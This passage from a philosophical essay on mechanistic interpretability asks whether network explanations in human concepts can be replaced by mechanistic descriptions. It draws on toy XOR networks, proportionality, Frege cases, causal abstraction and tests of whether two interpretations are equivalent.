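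The claim of uniqueness has a more basic problem, which is that nothing in the argument supports it. At most, an interpretation's success shows that it is close to the truth, and more than one interpretation can be close to the truth. On binary inputs, F's hidden activations are (0, 0), (1, 0) or (2, 1), and we can interpret them in at least two ways:

- The first unit counts how many inputs are on, and the second signals that the count has reached two. The output is the count minus twice the signal.
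- The first unit adds the answers to two yes-or-no questions, "Is at least one input on?" and "Are both on?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The second unit answers only "Are both on?". Subtracting it twice leaves the answer to the first question minus the answer to the second.

Both interpretations predict every activation and every output exactly, so the no-miracles argument supports them equally. A defender can reply that they are the same explanation in different words. That may be true, but she then needs a way to tell when two descriptions give the same explanation, and the no-miracles argument doesn't provide one. Experiments could help settle whether larger networks have rival interpretations that differ more than these two.

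### Taking a network apart

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, defend a mechanistic approach without relying on ur-explanations. They think researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, by *decomposing* what the system does into smaller functions, *localising* each function in some part of the system, and *recomposing* the parts to check the result. Their main example, which Rabiza also uses, is the work of Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues on how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves.

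The researchers generated images that activated particular neurons as strongly as possible, and used these images to sort the neurons in the early layers into families. One family seemed to detect curves. They traced its connections back towards the input to work out how it did so. Filters that respond to edges at particular angles combine into detectors of rough lines, which combine into detectors of clearer lines and early curves, which combine into curve detectors.

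The neurons might still have detected only certain curved objects, not curves in general. So the researchers tested them on artificial curves and found that changing the colour or fill didn't affect the neurons' responses. Then one of the researchers built a curve detector by hand, choosing each weight to fit their explanation. It responded to the test images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, one that the explanation would probably have failed if it were false. Severe tests also help when correct interpretations are rare, because few wrong ones pass.

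The circuit has over 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. Rabiza points out that the whole network has 5 to 6 million parameters, so the description covers only about 1% of them.

This explanation is clearly better than "the network looks for curves", because it describes how the network finds them. But nearly every step of it relies on the human concepts "line" and "curve". Kästner and Crook suggest in a footnote that we don't necessarily need concepts to explain how a trained network is organised. A defender of replacement could add that the hand-built detector works even if no one present knows what a curve is. Still, the researcher who chose its weights followed an explanation about lines and curves.

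Another of their examples is CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text. If someone stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Saying that the label affected the answer doesn't explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers looked inside CLIP and found neurons that respond to both images and text, which explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict.

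### When human concepts don't fit

A different argument for replacement is that human concepts can give a false picture of the computation. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) examines whether networks that recognise the same objects as people must have learned the concepts people use to do so, as is often argued. They need not have, because training rewards accurate predictions, however the network arrives at them. If all mistakes count as equally bad, the ideal network gives an image x the label y for which the probability P(Y = y | X = x) is highest. This formula doesn't specify which properties of the image the network should use.

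A network might distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Suppose 95% of the photographs with snow show wolves and 95% of those without snow show huskies. A network that responds only to snow will be right 95% of the time, but "it recognised a wolf" will be a false explanation of its answers.

Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. His evidence for human concepts includes transfer learning, in which a network reuses what it learned from one task on another. His evidence against them includes adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network go wrong. He is more sceptical that individual units represent human concepts. Units that supposedly represent a concept often respond only weakly to instances of it and don't play its role in the network's predictions.

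The wolf example supports replacing a false explanation, but the true one still uses a human concept, "snow". To support replacing human concepts altogether, we need a feature that no human concept fits. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) argues that networks may use such features. A *functional concept proxy* is a part of a network that gives it abilities similar to, or better than, those people get from concepts, but sometimes fails in ways that show it isn't a concept.

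Boge sets a modest standard for having concepts. If a dog treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, it may have concepts of that dog and of both roles, because it can combine them in different ways. But he thinks the typical mistakes of neural networks are a reason to doubt that they meet even this standard.

In the "Clever Hans problem", named after a horse whose owner thought it could do sums, a network relies on quirks of its data that don't hold elsewhere. Boge worries about the opposite case, in which a network relies on features that do hold elsewhere but for which people have no concept. One of his examples of a network's success in science is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, its predictions for two-thirds of the test cases were as accurate as experiments. Boge quotes a staff member of Foldit,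 an online protein-folding game, who said that an earlier version had improved predictions without directly improving anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

If a network uses a feature like this, any existing human concept we use to describe it will be wrong for some inputs. A researcher who describes the activations instead will avoid that error. This is a good argument that mechanistic descriptions can be more accurate, but they may not replace human concepts for long. Kästner and Crook respond to Boge's worry by arguing that scientists regularly invent the concepts they lack. They cite InceptionV1, where researchers found neurons that respond to the border between a finely detailed area and a smoother one, and named them "high-low frequency detectors". Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively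 about it, so this new concept counts as human.

Perhaps people could never grasp some of the concepts that networks use, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *alien concepts*. They conjecture that people can understand most or all of what matters to a network's behaviour, but they offer no argument for this and admit that interpretability research may be hopeless if it is false. Someone who wants to replace human concepts has a problem whether or not people can learn a network's concept. If they can, it becomes a human concept, and otherwise an explanation that uses it is no use to them and they are left with the record of the network's arithmetic.

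### How much the mechanists claim

Kästner and Crook, Rabiza, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that mechanistic research can correct or deepen what people believe about a network. Freiesleben and Boge give reasons to doubt that human concepts fit, which supports the first claim, about accuracy, but less directly.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closest to claiming that a mechanistic description is sufficient, because they hold that the reason for a network's prediction lies in its internal mechanisms. But they limit this claim to the network itself. If a chatbot uses tools or combines several networks, a description of one network may not explain what the chatbot does. They also warn that we may be unable to turn low-level explanations into higher-level ones, and compare this to the open question of whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from particle physics. Rabiza thinks that taking a network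 apart function by function may not reveal the rules that govern the whole. He adds that in some networks, the parts may depend on each other too much to separate cleanly.

None of these authors claims that we can do without human concepts. Kästner and Crook want mechanistic research to complement other methods of explaining AI, and note that it may be worth the resources only when the stakes are high. Rabiza thinks software developers may need a detailed explanation while most users want a simple one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the best explanation depends on which concepts the interpreter already has and what she wants to do. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe.

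They add that even automated methods of finding features depend on human assumptions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a program that rewrites a network's activations as combinations of features from a long list. Its users assume that only a few features are active at a time and that each is a direction in the activation space, and they choose the length of the list. Rabiza describes a study in which researchers at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to break down a layer of 512 neurons into over 4,000 features. The researchers found finer distinctions in the same layer when they used a longer list.

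Someone who thinks human concepts are dispensable can reply that the mechanism is the same for everyone, even if different people need different texts. This reply is fair on the ontic conception, but she still has to say which text should replace the one about France. If she chooses a list of features, she relies on people's assumptions about what counts as a feature. A record of the arithmetic would avoid those assumptions, but for a large model it would contain billions of steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call that a poor explanation. She can answer that their objection is about the act of explaining, since a patient enough reader could follow every step. To refute her, an opponent has to find a why-question whose answer isn't in the record.

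## The case that human-concept explanations say something more

Someone could check every step of a network's arithmetic and still not know which numbers mattered, or why the network gave a correct answer instead of an incorrect one. Philosophers of biology and psychology have long argued about whether lower-level accounts leave questions like these open. Their arguments apply to networks too, though some support abstraction in general rather than human concepts in particular.

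### Details that make no difference

Hilary Putnam imagined a board with two holes, a round one an inch across and a square one an inch wide. A rigid square peg 15/16 of an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. The geometrical explanation is that the peg is narrower than the square hole but measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, too wide for the round hole. A physicist could instead, in principle, calculate how every atom in the peg and the board moves. Putnam preferred the geometrical explanation, because the atoms matter here only by making the peg and the board rigid and giving them their shapes.

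In 1992, Stephen Yablo made a similar point with a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. It pecks at a scarlet target. If we say it pecked because the target was scarlet, we wrongly suggest that it would have ignored a crimson one. We avoid this by saying that it pecked because the target was red. Yablo's *proportionality* requirement is that a cause should include enough to produce its effect but no more.

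In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) reformulates proportionality in terms of interventions. An intervention on X is an idealised experiment that changes X and affects Y only through that change. For Woodward, X causes Y in given circumstances if some intervention on X would change Y. The target's being scarlet and its being red both count as causes of the pigeon's pecking, since replacing the target with a blue one would stop the pecking. But only the claim about red fully describes the conditions under which the pigeon pecks.

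Woodward adds the idea of *conditional irrelevance*. Suppose L is a detailed variable, U is a more abstract one, and E is the effect. L is conditionally irrelevant to E given U if, once U is fixed, further changes in L make no difference to E. The exact shade of the target matters to the pigeon, because changing scarlet to blue stops the pecking. But as long as the target stays red, changing its shade makes no difference to the pecking.

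We can apply this test to network F, which computes ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1). The inputs appear in the formula only as the sum x + y, so once we fix the sum, changing how it is split between x and y doesn't change the output. For example, F returns 0 on both (2, 0) and (1, 1), which have the same sum. Network G returns 2 on (2, 0) and 0 on (1, 1), because its output depends on the difference between the inputs. So we have a reason, apart from how the explanations sound, to explain F's outputs by a sum and G's by a difference.

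A language model might answer "Paris" both to "What is the capital of France?" and to "Which city is France's capital?", although many of its activations differ between the two. An explanation that lists all the activations for one wording is too specific, like "the target was scarlet" when any red target would have had the same effect. "The question was about France's capital" leaves out the unneeded detail, as "the target was red" does.

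A mechanist can accept all this without using the word "France". F's hidden units compute with the sum, so an explanation that cites the sum is already mechanistic. Likewise, if a researcher held the value along some direction d fixed and found that changing a language model's other activations didn't affect its answer, the proportional explanation would cite that value. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that biologists find mechanisms at many levels, from ecosystems down to molecules, and that no level is more mechanistic than the others. A neuron's firing can be a single step in one mechanism and the product of another, in which ion channels open and close. Proportionality is therefore an argument against unnecessary detail, which a mechanistic description can also leave out.

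### Does causation favour the abstract explanation?

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, doubts that the argument works even as a defence of abstraction. One of her examples is a car that crashes on a bend at 50 miles per hour. We could explain the crash with a variable whose values are "over 30" and "not over 30", or with one whose only values are "exactly 50" and "exactly 20". Woodward's theory allows both variables, because each has at least two values. The more specific variable also seems proportional, since the car crashes at 50 but not at 20. So proportionality, as Woodward originally defined it, gives us no reason to prefer the more abstract variable.

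Requiring the values to cover every possibility would rule out a variable limited to 50 and 20, but Franklin-Hall argues that it would also lead to explanations so abstract that they are almost empty. The ideal variable for the crash would group together every condition that could have caused it, including excessive speed, failed brakes and a collision with a truck. The explanation would then be that the car was in one of the conditions that make cars crash. She concludes that the theory needs stricter rules about which variables an explanation may use.

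Woodward agrees with Franklin-Hall that his earlier definition was inadequate, but he rejects another part of her argument. She thinks that if we ignore human limitations, the most detailed explanation is always the best, because it answers the most questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Woodward replies that an explanation has to display those answers, not just imply them. In the mid-1950s, Richard Feynman said he didn't understand superconductivity, even though he had helped create the theory that describes how electrons behave. Perhaps that theory implied an explanation, but physicists still had to work one out, and three of them won a Nobel Prize for doing so.

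This reply is weaker for networks than for physics. Nobody can write out a derivation of stock prices from particle physics, but a computer can print the arithmetic behind a network's answer. Woodward also accepts that a derivation can be on display even if no human can follow it. But the printout covers only one input. To learn which other questions would have led to "Paris", a reader would have to run the network on them or find a pattern in its weights, so a defender of replacement must offer more than the record of one calculation.

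### One description for different networks

A property is *multiply realised* if different things can have it because of different underlying parts. Almotahari and Gray give the example of ravens in *Frege Cases and Rationalizing Explanations*. Ravens normally have black feathers and two wings, but the genes behind these traits vary from bird to bird. We could replace each generalisation about ravens with a stricter one about genes, but we would then miss how the traits are connected, because natural selection acts on whole ravens, and black feathers are useful partly because of the birds' other traits.

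A third toy network, H, shows how this could apply to interpretability. It computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1), using three hidden units instead of two. Like F and G, it computes exclusive-or when each input is 0 or 1. On those inputs, we can describe both F and H as counting how many inputs are on and subtracting two if both are. F stores the count in one unit and H spreads it over two, so the counting description fits both networks, but an account of F's units doesn't fit H.

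We could also describe all three networks, including G, as checking whether exactly one input is on. But this description leaves out how they do it, and descriptions that cover more networks often explain less about each one.

A shared description can also be true without being explanatory. Almotahari and Gray note that pennies conduct electricity because they are metal, not because they are pennies. The concept of a raven is explanatory because natural selection produced and maintains the traits that ravens share. Training might play the same role for networks. Suppose several language models answer questions about France correctly because the same facts about France kept appearing in their training text. "France" then identifies a common source of their behaviour. It might not if the models merely happened to agree on a few test questions.

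The mechanist can reply that someone who asks why a particular network gave an answer is asking about that network, so how other networks do it is irrelevant. If the question is why many networks behave alike, the mechanist can look for an algorithm they share, as researchers did for modular addition. The shared algorithm for F and H uses the concept of counting, but researchers could also write it as a formula. Multiple realisation supports explanations in human concepts more directly when networks share a relation to something outside them, such as France, but no interesting internal structure.

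### Why the answer was right

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to explain AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to rain. These states combine a proposition, which can be true or false, with an attitude towards it. Knowing which concepts are active in a network isn't enough to identify the proposition or the attitude. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the network could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". And if a system represents members of some group being denied loans, that could be its goal or its belief about what often happens to them.

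Chalmers proposes that researchers aim for *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. A log for a chess program might show that its goal is to win, that it gives a certain move an 80% chance of leading to a win, and that it therefore has the goal of making that move. He doesn't think this requires the program to have a mind. He uses "attitude" broadly enough to cover even a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70.

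Chalmers accepts that we might be able to predict and explain everything an AI system does from its algorithm. But he thinks such an explanation could be too hard for people to understand, could miss generalisations, and would leave out *why* the system acted as it did. A mechanist will probably object to the last claim, since we can learn from the algorithm what caused the action. If "why" refers to the system's reasons, Chalmers has to show that the system has them.

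A simpler question that the algorithm can't answer alone is why a model got an answer right. Suppose a model says that the capital of France is Paris. If the French government had moved the capital to Lyon the night before, the model would have had the same weights and activations and given the same answer, but the answer would have been wrong. So to explain why the answer was right, we also need the fact that Paris is the capital, and probably an account of how the model learned it.

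Putnam's work on meaning suggests that what a model represents can depend on its surroundings. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the stuff in the oceans looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. People there call it "water", but their word doesn't refer to our water. Chalmers notes that if this is right, an AI system's beliefs probably depend on its environment as well as its computation. We can imagine two models with identical weights, one trained on our text and the other on identical text from a planet with its own "France". They would do the same arithmetic, but their answers would be about different countries.

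A mechanist can use the same example to argue the opposite. If both models print the same word after the same calculation, which country each one represents makes no further difference to the word. By Woodward's test, the country is conditionally irrelevant given the activations. This is a strong argument about why the model printed "Paris", but not about why that answer was right.

The two sides may therefore be trying to explain different things. Almotahari and Gray quote philosophers from across a century, from Frank Ramsey to Ruth Millikan, who connect beliefs and other representations with successful action. One of them, Nicholas Shea, says that what needs explaining is how a system behaves successfully in its environment. A mechanist can explain this too by adding facts about the environment to the description of the network. But her explanation will then mention France, so she will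 still be using the concept of France.

Chalmers suggests that we could often avoid this dependence on the environment by using *narrow content*, which depends only on a system's internal state. For example, we could describe a belief as being about "the clear liquid around here" instead of water. That description would fit both Earth and Twin Earth. It still uses human concepts, but it loses the connection to our own France, which was part of what seemed to be missing from the arithmetic.

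### How well do beliefs predict what a model will do?

Chalmers describes an experiment by Meng and colleagues on how the language model GPT-J completes "The Eiffel Tower is in …". They first disrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer output "Paris". Then they restored the original activations one part at a time and found that a middle layer was especially important for recovering the answer. By altering this layer, they could make the model output that the tower was in Rome. The altered model's output also included advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

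We can explain why the model's travel advice changed along with its answer by saying that Meng and colleagues changed what it believed. A list of altered weights wouldn't make this connection obvious. But Chalmers adds that the altered model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called …" with "the Eiffel Tower", as a person who believed that the tower was in Rome normally could. Anyone who relied on the supposed belief would have predicted the model's behaviour correctly when the prompt was about the tower, but incorrectly when it started from Rome.

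Chalmers thinks an explanation based on an algorithm will often predict better than one based on attitudes. He is a pluralist about explanation, and claims only that attitudes are useful for many purposes and have advantages that algorithms lack. His position is therefore compatible with the mechanist's claim that her description is more accurate, but not with the claim that she could answer every why-question without mentioning attitudes.

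### Two names for one singer

Researchers who do use attitudes have to decide how finely to distinguish them. In an example from Almotahari and Gray, Frederica knows her neighbour as Stefani Germanotta and doesn't realise that Stefani is the singer Lady Gaga. Frederica wants Stefani to be happy. If she learns that "Stefani" is unhappy, she phones to cheer her up, but if she hears on the radio that "Lady Gaga" is unhappy, she does nothing.

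The two names refer to one woman, so "Stefani is unhappy" and "Lady Gaga is unhappy" are true in exactly the same possible circumstances. Yet only one of them seems to fit after "Frederica phoned because she believed that …". If the difference lies in what she believed, psychological explanation needs contents that are finer than reference, and finer than possible worlds. Philosophers have responded in three main ways:

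- *Fregeans* say that Frederica has two beliefs with different contents, because each presents the woman in a different way.
- *Relationists*, including Fine, say that the difference lies in the relation between her belief and her desire. When she thinks of "Stefani" in both, the two are *coordinated*, meaning that her mind treats them as being about the same person.
- *Russellians* say that the content of a belief consists only of the things and properties it is about, so both beliefs have the same content.

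Almotahari and Gray defend the Russellian view. Their rule is that, other things being equal, someone who wants a person to be happy and believes that person is unhappy will try to cheer them up. Frederica is an exception, since she hears about "Lady Gaga" on the radio and does nothing. But they argue that she doesn't refute the rule, just as albino ravens don't refute the claim that ravens are normally black. Albino ravens are exceptions because of something unusual in their genes, and Frederica is one because of something unusual in how her mind stores information.

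To show that her case is abnormal, Almotahari and Gray consider how people usually come to have beliefs and desires that fit together. People who care about Stefani visit her, talk to her and notice her mood. They add what they learn to what they already know about "Stefani", so their new beliefs are coordinated with their desires. Learning something useful about Stefani under another name is a matter of luck. Almotahari and Gray use "normal" to mean the result of a mind working as it should, not merely what happens most often.

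It's less clear what counts as normal for a language model. Chalmers reports that Meng and colleagues' method seems sensitive to words rather than concepts, with "Cheese" and its French translation "Fromage" handled quite separately. So the model may store some of what it has learned about cheese under one word and some under the other, as Frederica does with her neighbour. A model also learns mostly by predicting text, not by meeting people. Uncoordinated information might therefore ordinarily result from training, and treating it as an exception could hide an important fact about the model.

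If the Russellians are right, the difference between Frederica's two beliefs is in how her mind implements them. This helps the mechanist, because a mechanistic description of a network would include that kind of difference, while an explanation that mentioned only what the model believed about cheese would leave it out. If the Fregeans are right, the difference is part of the content of the beliefs. A mechanist could still describe the activations behind it, but she would have to identify them as two ways of representing cheese.

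### What a reader can use

A different argument against replacement is that explanations should produce understanding, and people can't understand a billion numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare good explanations to compressed data, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's work on understanding. They add that not every compression is a good explanation. A zip file is shorter than the original document, but reading it doesn't help anyone understand the document.

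A network with ten inputs, each 0 or 1, might return 1 when an odd number of them are 1. A full table of its behaviour would have 1,024 rows, but a reader who knows what "odd" means can replace it with one sentence. For a reader who doesn't, we could write "start with 0, and switch between 0 and 1 once for every input that is 1". This is almost as short, and it is a procedure that a mechanist would be happy to use. So the value of compression doesn't automatically favour human concepts. But it's hard to think of a comparably short procedure for recognising questions about France that doesn't mention France.

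Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanations *theory-laden* because the best one depends on the reader's concepts, and *value-laden* because it depends on her purpose. They quote Dmitry's Koan, the principle that we can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. At maximum precision, an explanation would include a lot of noise.

They add that we have to choose how to measure precision. Suppose the explanation "it recognised a question about France" correctly predicts a model's answers 98% of the time. This explanation is very precise if we measure by the average case, but the other 2% could make it useless if we measure by the worst case.

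A mechanist can reply that all this shows only that human concepts are convenient. Thompson's *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* supports this reply by separating explanation from understanding. Following the philosopher Henk de Regt, Thompson distinguishes the feeling of understanding, the ability to use a theory, and understanding a phenomenon by having a good explanation of it. People can feel that they understand something when they don't, and they can become skilled at using a false theory. What they find intelligible also changes over time, but the truth of an explanation changes only if the phenomenon does.

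Thompson warns that preferring intelligible explanations may lead scientists away from the truth, because the true explanation of a complex system could itself be complex. She still gives intelligibility some weight, but less than truth. People find "it recognised France" easier to understand than a list of activations. On her view, this is a reason to look for simpler descriptions of the network, but not evidence that the list leaves anything out.

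The reply works when two people ask the same question and one of them needs a simpler answer, but people with different purposes often ask different questions. An engineer may want to know which weights to change, while a teacher may want to know whether a model's answers about France are reliable. The teacher's answer has to cover whether what the model has learned about France is true, so it is not just a simplified version of the engineer's answer.

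### Which differences possible worlds can capture

Most of these arguments don't depend on hyperintensionality. A crimson target is red without being scarlet, so possible worlds can distinguish the two explanations of why the pigeon pecked. They can also distinguish "this network counts its inputs" from "this network has two hidden units", if "this network" means whichever network a laboratory happens to be using. If France had moved its capital, the model would have printed the same word, but its answer would have been wrong. Someone who thinks a statement's content is just the set of worlds where it is true can accept all three distinctions.

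Frederica's beliefs are different, because what she believes under one name is true in exactly the same circumstances as what she believes under the other. If the Fregeans or the relationists are right, an explanation of what she does has to be hyperintensional. The argument from understanding applies to both kinds of difference, since one of two necessarily equivalent descriptions can be much easier to use. But Williamson would accept that too, and still say that the two descriptions have the same content.

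Even the ordinary differences disappear if we fix everything about the case. We found that F depends on the sum of its inputs by comparing (2, 0) with (1, 1), and we needed two networks to show that the same description can fit different parts. If we consider only what F computes on (1, 1), every truth about that computation is necessary. To say that one of these truths matters more than another, we have to decide which other inputs, networks or altered activations to compare this case with.

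## Tests for whether two interpretations of a network are equivalent

Researchers have proposed several criteria that we can use to test whether two *interpretations* of a network are equivalent. An interpretation is an algorithm, described at a certain level of detail, that the network is supposed to carry out on a task, and a task is a set of inputs. The criteria differ in whether they compare the network's outputs on different inputs, the activations that lead to those outputs, the effects of altering those activations, or the whole range of networks that could carry out the same algorithm.

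Two algorithms for the exclusive-or of inputs x and y, each 0 or 1, will serve as examples. The *counting algorithm* counts how many inputs are 1 and separately computes, also from the inputs, a signal that is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. It then returns the count minus twice the signal. The *comparing algorithm* computes how far x exceeds y (0 if it doesn't) and how far y exceeds x (0 if it doesn't), then adds the two results. Network F, which computes ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1), seems to count its inputs. Network G, which computes ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x), seems to compare them.

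### Same outputs and same activations

Under the least strict criterion, two interpretations are equivalent if they give the same output on every input in the task. The counting and comparing algorithms agree on all four binary inputs, so they are equivalent on that task, as are the networks F and G. Adding the input (2, 0) would distinguish the networks, but it would also change the question, because someone who wants to know how F handles binary inputs may not care how it handles other numbers.

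Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a criterion, explanatory faithfulness, that also depends on how closely an interpretation's steps match the network's activations at each layer. The table compares the counting algorithm with both networks.

| Input (x, y) | Count, signal | F's hidden units | G's hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
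| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The algorithm matches F on every input but matches G on only two, and it matches on (1, 0) only because of which unit we list first. F's hidden layer encodes how many inputs are on but not which ones, while G's encodes which input is on when exactly one is, but has the same values when neither is on as when both are.

This criterion separates F from G, but it has two weaknesses. One is that it compares numbers with numbers, and the steps of an algorithm don't always have numerical values. If we rescale G so that its hidden activations are ten times larger but its outputs stay the same, we need a rule for reading a 10 as a 1, which the definition doesn't supply.

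The other weakness is that activations can match an algorithm without affecting the network's output. Suppose we add F's two hidden units to G but give them output weights of zero. An interpretation of a large network has to ignore most of its units, so a researcher might look only at these two. They would match the counting algorithm perfectly, although the network still gets its answers by comparing. To find this out, she would have to change their values and see that the output stays the same.

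### Matching the effects of interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) addresses both weaknesses. It treats a network and an algorithm as two *causal models*. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that gives its value in terms of the others. F has five variables: two inputs, two hidden units and an output. The counting algorithm also has five: two inputs, the count, the signal and an output.

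To claim that a network carries out an algorithm, we first need an *alignment* between them. The alignment assigns each variable in the algorithm a separate group of network variables and translates the group's values into values of the algorithm's variable. It can leave out some network variables.

We then intervene on the network by fixing some of its variables at chosen values. Call the network N, the algorithm A and the intervention i. N[i] is the network after the intervention, and Solve(N[i]) lists the values that all its variables then take. The alignment gives us a function τ, which translates such lists into the algorithm's terms, and a function ω, which translates interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that ω can translate,

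τ(Solve(N[i])) = Solve(A[ω(i)]).

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm.

For F, we can align the count with the first hidden unit and the signal with the second. On input (1, 1), the hidden units are 2 and 1, and F returns 0. If we set the second unit to 0, F returns 2. The matching intervention on the counting algorithm turns off the signal and leaves the count at 2, and the algorithm also returns 2. Since F combines its units as the algorithm combines the count and the signal, every other intervention on the units also gives the same output as the matching intervention on the algorithm.

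Setting G's second hidden unit to 0 on (1, 1) leaves G's output at 0, because the unit was already 0. This doesn't show that G isn't counting, since something else in G might hold the count. But G's hidden activations are the same on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so any part of the hidden layer that held the count would have to represent zero and two with the same values. Geiger and colleagues point out that when one state would need two translations like this, the abstraction fails for that alignment. Here it fails for every alignment. The comparing algorithm fits G but fails for F in the same way, because F's hidden activations don't distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0).

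Alignments can also merge several units into one variable. Network H, which computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1), spreads the count over two units. We can align the count with the sum of those two units' values and the signal with the third unit. If we run H on (1, 1) but replace the first two values with 0 and 1 and leave the third at 1, H returns 0 + 1 − 2 = −1. The algorithm also returns 1 − 2 = −1 when the count is one and the signal is on. So F and H share an interpretation despite having different parts. Multiplying a network's activations by ten also preserves the interpretation, because we can adjust the translation.

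### Where the new values come from

In these examples, every replacement value was one that the units take on some input. Researchers often use only such values, because they may not know how to translate any others. In an *interchange intervention*, they run the network on one input, the base, but replace some of its activations with those from another input, the source. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. It measures the degree of fit when a network matches an algorithm imperfectly.

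The swap has to mix parts of two runs. If we copied a whole hidden layer of F or G from the source, the network would return its usual output for the source, and we would only be checking outputs again.

Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this on a task with two pairs of shapes, where each shape is one of three kinds. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results agree. Suppose the base input is two triangles followed by a triangle and a square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". If we copy in the result for the first pair from a source input where the first pair doesn't match, the answer should become "true". The researchers set a small network's weights by hand to carry out the algorithm, and used code to confirm that the network and the algorithm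 agree on all 81 inputs and on every such swap, including swaps from two sources at once.

When they trained the network instead, they couldn't tell from its weights whether it used this algorithm. Its units didn't correspond to the two checks. But they could learn a rotation of the activation space, which is a change to new axes that each mix several units. After this rotation, the algorithm was an abstraction of the network. The variables of an interpretation can therefore correspond to directions in activation space instead of units.

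Another example from Geiger and colleagues shows how an algorithm can match a network's output on every input and still fail under intervention. The network finds the larger of two positive numbers by computing ½(ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) + ReLU(x + y)). They simplify it by dropping the third unit as a separate variable, merging the first two, and then keeping only whether x is at least as large as y. The resulting algorithm returns x if so and y otherwise, and they present it as an abstraction of the network.

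It gives the right output for every pair of numbers, but it doesn't seem to meet their definition. Suppose x is 3 and y is 1, so the hidden units are 2, 0 and 4. If we replace the first two with 0 and 2, their values when x is 1 and y is 3, the network returns ½(0 + 2 + 4), which is still 3. The same swap makes the algorithm treat y as the larger number, so it returns 1. The network adds the gap between its inputs to their sum and halves the result, without ever picking one of the inputs. An algorithm that did the same would pass the test.

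Causal abstraction separates F from G only if the algorithm has enough detail. An algorithm whose only intermediate variable is whether exactly one input is on, "yes" or "no", is an abstraction of both networks, because it doesn't specify how they compute that variable. In F, hidden activations of (1, 0) mean "yes" and all others mean "no". In G, (0, 0) means "no" and all others mean "yes".

### Comparing every possible implementation

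All three criteria check an interpretation against a particular network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, compares two interpretations by considering every network that could implement them. A network *implements* an interpretation if the interpretation is an abstraction of the network under a permitted alignment, with at most a small error in the output. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

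By this criterion, the counting and comparing algorithms are not equivalent, because F implements the counting algorithm but not the comparing one. Neither is equivalent to the yes-or-no algorithm. Every implementation of the counting algorithm also implements the yes-or-no algorithm, since we can merge the count and the signal into a single yes or no. But G implements the yes-or-no algorithm and does not implement the counting algorithm.

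Sun and Toneva treat equivalence as a matter of degree. They measure the distance between two networks of the same architecture using the networks' activations. The distance between two interpretations is the farthest that any implementation of one lies from the nearest implementation of the other. They also define an interpretation's *compression* as the greatest distance between two of its own implementations. An interpretation that leaves out a lot usually has high compression, because very different networks can implement it.

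Nobody can list every implementation of an interpretation, and for most models nobody knows the interpretation to begin with. So Sun and Toneva propose an algorithm, Congruity, that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without saying what it is:

1. Make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. The variants should have the same interpretation as the original.
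2. Check whether the first model's activations are at least as similar to those of one of its variants as to those of the second model. Score 1 if they are and 0 if not.
3. Do the same for the second model, and add the two scores.
4. Repeat many times and take the average total, s. The congruity is 1 − |s − 1|.

If the two models share an interpretation, each should be no closer to its own variants than to the other model. Each check then has an even chance of going either way, so the total and the congruity both average about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variants, the total is 2 and the congruity is 0. If the first model is closer to its own variants 90% of the time and the second 80% of the time, the total is 1.7 and the congruity is 0.3.

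The algorithm measures similarity by checking how well a linear transformation can turn each model's activations into the other's. No transformation, linear or not, could do this for F and G, since each hidden layer loses a distinction that the other keeps. But F and H aren't perfectly similar either, because H's hidden layer records which input is on and F's loses that information. The algorithm therefore compares the models with their variants instead of requiring a perfect match.

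Sun and Toneva also prove that similarity of activations limits how far apart two interpretations can be. In simplified form,

distance between interpretations ≤ their two compressions + dissimilarity of activations + errors.

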